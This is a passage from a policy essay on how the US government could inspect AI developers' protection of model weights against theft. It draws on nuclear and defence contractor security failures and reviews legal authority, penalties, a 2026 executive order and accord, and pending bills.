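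The Secretary of the Navy commissioned an independent review after this and other losses. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) concluded that self-reporting had "demonstrably failed" and that the department knew of only a very small share of incidents. Companies had 72 hours to report a breach but were often slow, partly to avoid embarrassment. The Navy had set deadlines for contractors to meet stricter standards but did not enforce those deadlines. The reviewers conducted 85 interviews and 31 site visits but did not investigate individual thefts, so their report explains why the Navy was badly informed, not how these hackers got in. They also recommended extending protection beyond what the Navy already guarded to "that which our rivals want".

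The outside assessments that the Pentagon suspended in July 2026 would have covered many networks like this one. In its memorandum, the Pentagon cited the cost and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*.

### Faults that recur

| | Y-12, 2012 | Peach Bottom, 2007 | Navy contractor, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
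| What had inspectors or the operator reported? | High ratings, based on the contractors' self-assessments | No evidence of sleeping guards | No routine government check of such networks |
| Which control failed? | Cameras, and the guards' response to alarms | Supervision of guards in the ready room | Not public |
| Who knew? | Contractor and federal officials had a daily list of broken equipment | Guards and a former manager, who told the NRC | Officials knew that China targeted contractors, but no specific warning is public |
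| What changed? | Faster repairs, more barriers, one contractor in charge | New guard company, surprise inspections, review of how the NRC handles allegations | New oversight role for DCSA, then outside assessments that the Pentagon suspended |

In all three cases, as at Sellafield, the organizations investigated themselves. Sellafield assured its regulator that it was carrying out tests it had skipped, but self-investigation can also fail without anyone lying. Exelon's investigators looked in the towers because the referral mentioned towers, and Y-12's contractors disclosed their broken equipment every day.

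Inspectors also missed problems because they had set the scope of their inspections too narrowly. The Navy's data was outside the network that classified inspections cover. The problem was milder at the nuclear sites, where one review examined the alarms but not the guards, and another examined the guard towers but not the ready room.

People inside both nuclear sites had raised concerns that managers or regulators did not pursue. Before the break-in at Y-12, the guard company raised many concerns about the new security equipment and recommended delaying some of it. The project manager classed many of these concerns as "enhancements" to deal with later. It is unclear whether addressing them would have affected the break-in.

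### What three breaches cannot show

Nobody knows how many other sites had the same faults and no breach. If half of all guarded sites tolerate a serious fault for months, there is a one-in-eight chance that three breached sites would all have one, even if such faults had no effect on security. Successful defences are also mostly secret, so nobody can count the thefts that inspection prevented.

The Y-12 inquiry came closest to comparing a breached site with sites that had not been breached. Headquarters officials told the inspectors that similar weapons sites generally repaired critical equipment within 24 hours. Those sites had no comparable break-in that summer, but the inspectors did not verify the repair times, and the protesters had not tried to break in anywhere else that night. Inspectors could make a stronger comparison by asking the same questions at a random sample of sites where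 nothing had gone wrong.

The public record also over-represents breaches that someone wanted to publicise. The protesters at Y-12 sought attention, a guard at Peach Bottom made a video, and Edward Snowden gave the files he copied to journalists. A foreign service that steals model weights would try to hide the theft. These cases are therefore better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it fails or which fault matters most.

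### Four questions for an AI developer

An inspector could begin with tolerated faults by asking which protections for the weights are out of service, since when, and what a thief could do with all of them missing. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, has a broken limit on outgoing traffic and has assigned an engineer to watch a graph instead. The inspector should send out a dummy file at three in the morning and see whether the engineer notices. This stopgap should also have an expiry date, after which the developer must repair the limit or disconnect the servers. To find out whether false alarms have made staff careless, the inspector could plant 20 realistic alerts over a month. If staff dismissed six without investigating, the developer should not count on its monitoring to catch a thief.

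To check for self-investigation, an inspector can ask, "Who investigated your last serious security complaint, and who would have been to blame if it was true?" If the head of infrastructure investigated a complaint about the infrastructure team, the inspector should repeat the investigation. The inspector should choose whom to interview, starting with that team, and visit the places mentioned in the complaint.

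Given the Navy theft, an inspector could ask the developer what a foreign intelligence service would want that is outside the systems the inspector has been shown. Alder's finished weights might be well protected while a nearly finished copy is on a research cluster, or while the answers used to train Cedar, its small imitator, are in a shared folder. Several ordinary documents might together explain how to train a rival model. The inspector could ask five engineers separately what they would steal, then check whether the developer's security plan covers those items.

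Finally, the inspector should ask which staff warnings the site closed last year as unsubstantiated, and whether the check made on each one could have found the problem. The inspector needs to read the original complaints, because a summary may omit the detail that matters, and should offer to speak to the people who made them. If an engineer reported that colleagues were approving each other's requests to copy weights without reading them, a log showing two approvals for every copy would not show whether anyone had read the requests. Asking a few approvers to explain what they had approved the day before would test this much better.

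## Legal authority and penalties for inspecting AI developers

Inspectors can count on answers only where a company has to give them. Defence contractors cooperate because they want access to classified information, and nuclear operators because they could otherwise lose their licences. An AI developer owns its model weights, and no federal statute requires it to hold a licence for them. As of early December 2026, it could legally refuse entry to federal inspectors.

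### What failure costs a contractor or a nuclear operator

DCSA's strongest sanction is to take away a company's access to classified information. If a contractor can't protect that information, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified material or winning new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. DCSA can also revoke the clearance. The hypothetical radar company, which has only one classified contract, might not survive either sanction.

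The NISPOM has no schedule of fines, but the Department of Energy can fine the contractors that run its weapons laboratories. In 2007 the department proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California after a worker took classified files home from Los Alamos.

Nuclear regulators have a wider choice of penalties. The NRC can fine a company for each day that a violation continues, change or suspend its licence, or shut the site. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom for about two years because reactor operators were sleeping in the control room. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales every day it is idle, roughly three times the NRC's maximum daily fine for a violation. Britain's regulator can also prosecute, and a court fined Sellafield's operator £332,500 after one such prosecution.

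All these sanctions work because the company needs something that the government can withhold. An AI developer has much less to lose. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, including $400 million from classified contracts. Losing all of these contracts would cut its revenue by 1 per cent, and it might well accept that rather than change how its researchers work.

### Whether officials could classify weights

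Classifying the weights would bring them under the NISPOM without a new inspection law. Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classification. An authorised official must make the decision, and must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government.

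An official could probably satisfy every condition for classifying Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, except ownership. Wanting to control a company's file isn't enough, because the order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition. A president could rewrite these definitions without Congress, but the developer could then sue for compensation and argue that the president had no power to make its property secret.

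The Atomic Energy Act reaches further into private work. Its category of Restricted Data covers weapon designs, the production of nuclear material for weapons, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the act to classify parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. In 1979 the government used it to win a court injunction stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case once similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the act could constitutionally go that far.

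If Alder could reliably produce a workable bomb design, the department might argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. The developer would reply that nobody can find the design in the file and that the model does thousands of other things. The act would not help with a model whose danger comes from its skill at hacking or biology.

Classification would also impose too many restrictions. Engineers who maintained the machines serving customers would need clearances, which would exclude most foreigners, and every data centre would need approval to hold classified material. Officials would have to decide whether customers received classified information when the model answered them.

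Congress created a less familiar category in nuclear law, Safeguards Information, that would fit weights better. A power plant's owner writes and keeps its own detailed security plans, but since 1980 this category has let the NRC dictate how the owner protects them. The plans aren't classified, so readers don't need a clearance, but they do need a background check and a reason to see them. Leaking the plans can still bring fines or prison. Congress could create a similar category for Category I weights, which would give inspectors a rule to enforce without making the developer's whole business secret.

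Export law also applies to private technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but four months later a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Even if the rule had stayed in place, it would have given officials little reason to inspect servers inside the United States.

### A developer with a classified contract

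A developer that takes on classified work does come under the NISPOM, but only for that work. Suppose Birch's developer trains a copy of the chatbot on secret Navy documents and runs it on a classified network. The manual would apply roughly as follows:

| At the developer | Does the NISPOM apply? |
|---|---|
| The Navy's documents | Yes |
| The adapted copy of Birch | Almost certainly, because its answers could reveal what the documents contain |
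| The classified computers it runs on | Yes |
| The original Birch weights | No |
| The cluster that trained them | No |
| Engineers who handle only the original | No |

A thief who wanted Birch's general abilities would steal the original rather than the Navy's copy, and DCSA could still rate the company Superior that same week.

Some security benefits would extend beyond the contracted work. The government would examine foreign ownership of the whole company, and a senior manager would need a clearance. The Navy could also add a clause requiring the developer to protect the original weights, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained them could look for ways to cause errors in the Navy's copy. However, the developer could escape the clause by giving up the contract.

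### Four options from RAND

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues examined how officials and industries get companies to follow security rules. They studied seven American compliance regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where any of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

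The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors fit this finding. The requirements were detailed and the False Claims Act provided a real penalty, but the Pentagon did so little verification that MORSECORP could report a score 246 points too high.

The study outlines three regimes that AI developers might face, and a voluntary alternative:

| Option | Who checks | What follows failure | Security | Compliance | Burden |
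|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections and government penetration tests | Repair plans, rising penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Outside assessors, in a programme run by a federal agency | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
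| Industry certification | Outside auditors, reporting to an industry body | Public disclosure, loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Nothing | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who acknowledge that their data did not show which kind of regime makes companies most secure. Compliance is a poor substitute for evidence of security. For example, DCSA finds 99 per cent of facilities in general conformity but does not know how much information they leak.

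Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI could become and on whether the market gives companies enough reason to be careful. The market probably doesn't give developers enough reason to protect weights that a foreign intelligence service wants, because customers may never hear about a theft and much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers.

Officials could start the authorisation scheme with purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress, which gives it a practical advantage over the other options that involve government. But requirements strict enough to stop a foreign state might lead developers to sell elsewhere. Of the four options, only standards set by law are meant to stop foreign states at every developer of high-risk models.

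### The June order and the September accord

The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer may let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that its section on these models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

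The order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, but its security terms for covered models apply to the government's own access. While these terms might prevent a leak from an agency's computers, they don't give anyone the right to inspect the developer's computers.

A developer that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's analysis, warn that it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The pressure to take part may be stronger than that, since Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the framework that officials drew up under the order as a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished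 when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell whether officials ask about the security of weights.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check the monitoring again. A board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

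These layers resemble good practice at a nuclear site, but as Mascellino describes them, they guard against models hacking other people's systems or helping with biological and chemical weapons, not against theft of the models. An auditor could therefore confirm that all four layers work even if 300 people at the developer can copy the weights.

The accord also has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies and the president's AI task force agreed official deadlines on 3 December, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the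 deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each developer will therefore pick its auditor before the companies have settled what the auditor should check. The nuclear industry made similar promises when it hired Wackenhut to stage mock attacks on plants that Wackenhut itself guarded, and the NRC could not enforce them.

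### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would create firmer powers, though none is law. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to explain how they secured unpublished weights. They would also have had to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to check twice a year that they were meeting the draft's safety requirements. Violations could have cost up to $1 million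 a day.

The version of the bill introduced in July set developers' duties according to their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It counted unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if no harm followed, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. GAO would have reported annually on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audited. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards.

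Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before developers deployed them, whether internally or publicly. It would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues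 note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to do so.

| Measure | Who checks | Security of weights | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The NSA decides which models are covered; nobody inspects the developer | Only while the government has access | No penalty, but perhaps fewer contracts |
| September accord | Internal staff, then an auditor the developer hires | Not among the four layers | No legal penalty |
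| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | In the June draft and the July bill; uncertain since the revision | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Uncertain | The developer cannot release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Uncertain | Civil penalties, a blocked release, liability for harm |

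Hashim and colleagues' comparison covers testing, liability and the power to block models, but not the theft of weights. A bill that left out theft would have a serious gap. By the time a developer asks for permission to release a model, the weights have existed for weeks or months, and refusing permission does not protect them from theft. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier because it covers internal use, but still only after training.

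Its liability rule might not help much either. The rule would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a foreign intelligence service stole Alder and used it to attack a hospital, the developer could argue that the rule didn't apply because the thief had intended the attack.

Some laws already address how AI developers secure their models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws on the most advanced models. Nearly all the state and international frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* examines require security measures such as protecting weights. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable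 models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These laws give developers a reason to describe their security truthfully. Without regular inspections, though, officials may discover a false description only after a theft or through a whistleblower.

### A right of entry and a useful penalty

An inspection law would need to give inspectors a legal way to enter AI developers' premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. They can get one fairly easily, without suspecting a crime, by showing that they chose the site under a reasonable inspection plan. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards.

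Congress could avoid relying on that exception by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence, as it is in the nuclear industry. Without such a condition, inspectors should obtain a warrant before they travel, so that a developer does not gain time to hide its faults by refusing entry.

The law would also need penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the June draft, comes to $365 million over a year. That would deter the developer in the earlier example, which could save $50 million a year on protection, if the chance of discovery were 50 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent. The number of inspectors therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

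A developer would fear suspension more, but a regulator would have to use it differently from the NRC. Switching off Birch would cut off millions of customers and leave its weights on the same badly protected servers. The regulator could instead stop the developer from copying weights to new data centres, make it encrypt idle copies, or forbid new training runs until it repaired the fault. These orders would disrupt the company's plans more than its customers, and the first two would immediately make theft harder.

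### Cost, delay and small companies

Opponents argue that inspection would slow down an industry in which months matter. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says America must lead in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". Mitch and colleagues also accept that very strict rules could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness. The bargaining over the June order suggests how much companies mind waiting. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30.

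Security inspection need not delay a release in the same way. If the regulator approves the security plan before training starts, inspectors can do most of their work while the developer works. The everyday controls are a bigger burden, because researchers who used to open files freely would have to ask a colleague or use restricted software.

Theft also reduces a developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would wipe out that lead, and inspection cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Inspection then preserves an average of 0.1 × 6 months, or about 18 days of lead a year. If it slows the developer by less than that, the country benefits overall, even without counting the harm a thief could do with the model. The benefit would be smaller if the rival could catch up anyway by training on the model's answers.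 Nobody knows the real probabilities, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the policy.

Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies from competition. Guards, vetting and isolated servers might cost $20 million a year regardless of how many customers a developer has. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $40 billion, and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Large companies would also have more staff to help write the rules, as defence contractors helped write DCSA's rating.

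The usual reply is to inspect only the few companies whose models are dangerous, most of which can easily afford it. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance. This approach works for Alder but less well for Cedar, the small model that imitates it. A start-up could train Cedar cheaply, and it would still belong in Category I. Exempting small companies would leave some of the easiest targets unguarded. It would be better to let them rent space in a data centre that the regulator has already inspected, so that several companies share the cost.

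Some doubt that outsiders could judge these systems at all. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI is changing faster than the methods for evaluating it. This objection applies more strongly to testing a model's behaviour than to checking who can read a file, because access lists and traffic limits work much as they did before language models existed, although the chips and software around them keep changing.

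### State power and leaky inspectors

An agency that can enter a developer's offices and stop its work could abuse both powers. A president might threaten a company whose chief executive had criticised the government, or officials might use a security visit to learn about a product they wanted. Intelligence agencies also have mixed motives. The NSA, for example, protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

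The government can put pressure on developers without a law, so refusing to pass one does not remove this danger. The unpublished framework that Conner describes is hard for a company to challenge or for Congress to supervise. LawAI, a legal research group, praised the Great American AI Act as a serious attempt to deal with national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". A statute could confine inspectors to security, make them give written reasons for an order, and let the developer appeal to a court within days. It could also make an emergency suspension lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and whether they adopt provisions like these would be a test of that promise.

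*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies and points to the government examiners already at major banks and nuclear plants. Those examples show that private companies can work with officials on the premises. They are less reassuring about AI, because the government badly wants the technology and might use examiners to obtain it, whereas a president does not need a bank examiner's help to obtain money.

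Inspectors' files could also leak. They would list the unrepaired weaknesses of every leading developer, which would save a foreign intelligence service years of work. The government has failed to protect sensitive files before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, including many who held security clearances.

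The regulator can limit what a thief could steal through its inspectors. Inspectors can check who has access to the weights without having a copy, or an account that could make one. They could also leave their detailed notes on the developer's computers and take away only a list of faults with deadlines for fixing them. A stolen list would lose most of its value once the developer had made the repairs.

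A corrupt inspector would still be a risk. If each of 45 regulatory staff had the same invented 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attempting theft as a developer's employees, the chance that at least one would try in a given year would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁵, or 4.4 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the 2,000 employees who could copy the weights in the earlier example. If inspection led that developer to cut access to 60 people, the yearly chance that any of those 60 or the 45 staff would try would be about 10 per cent. The inspectors would not hold any weights to steal.
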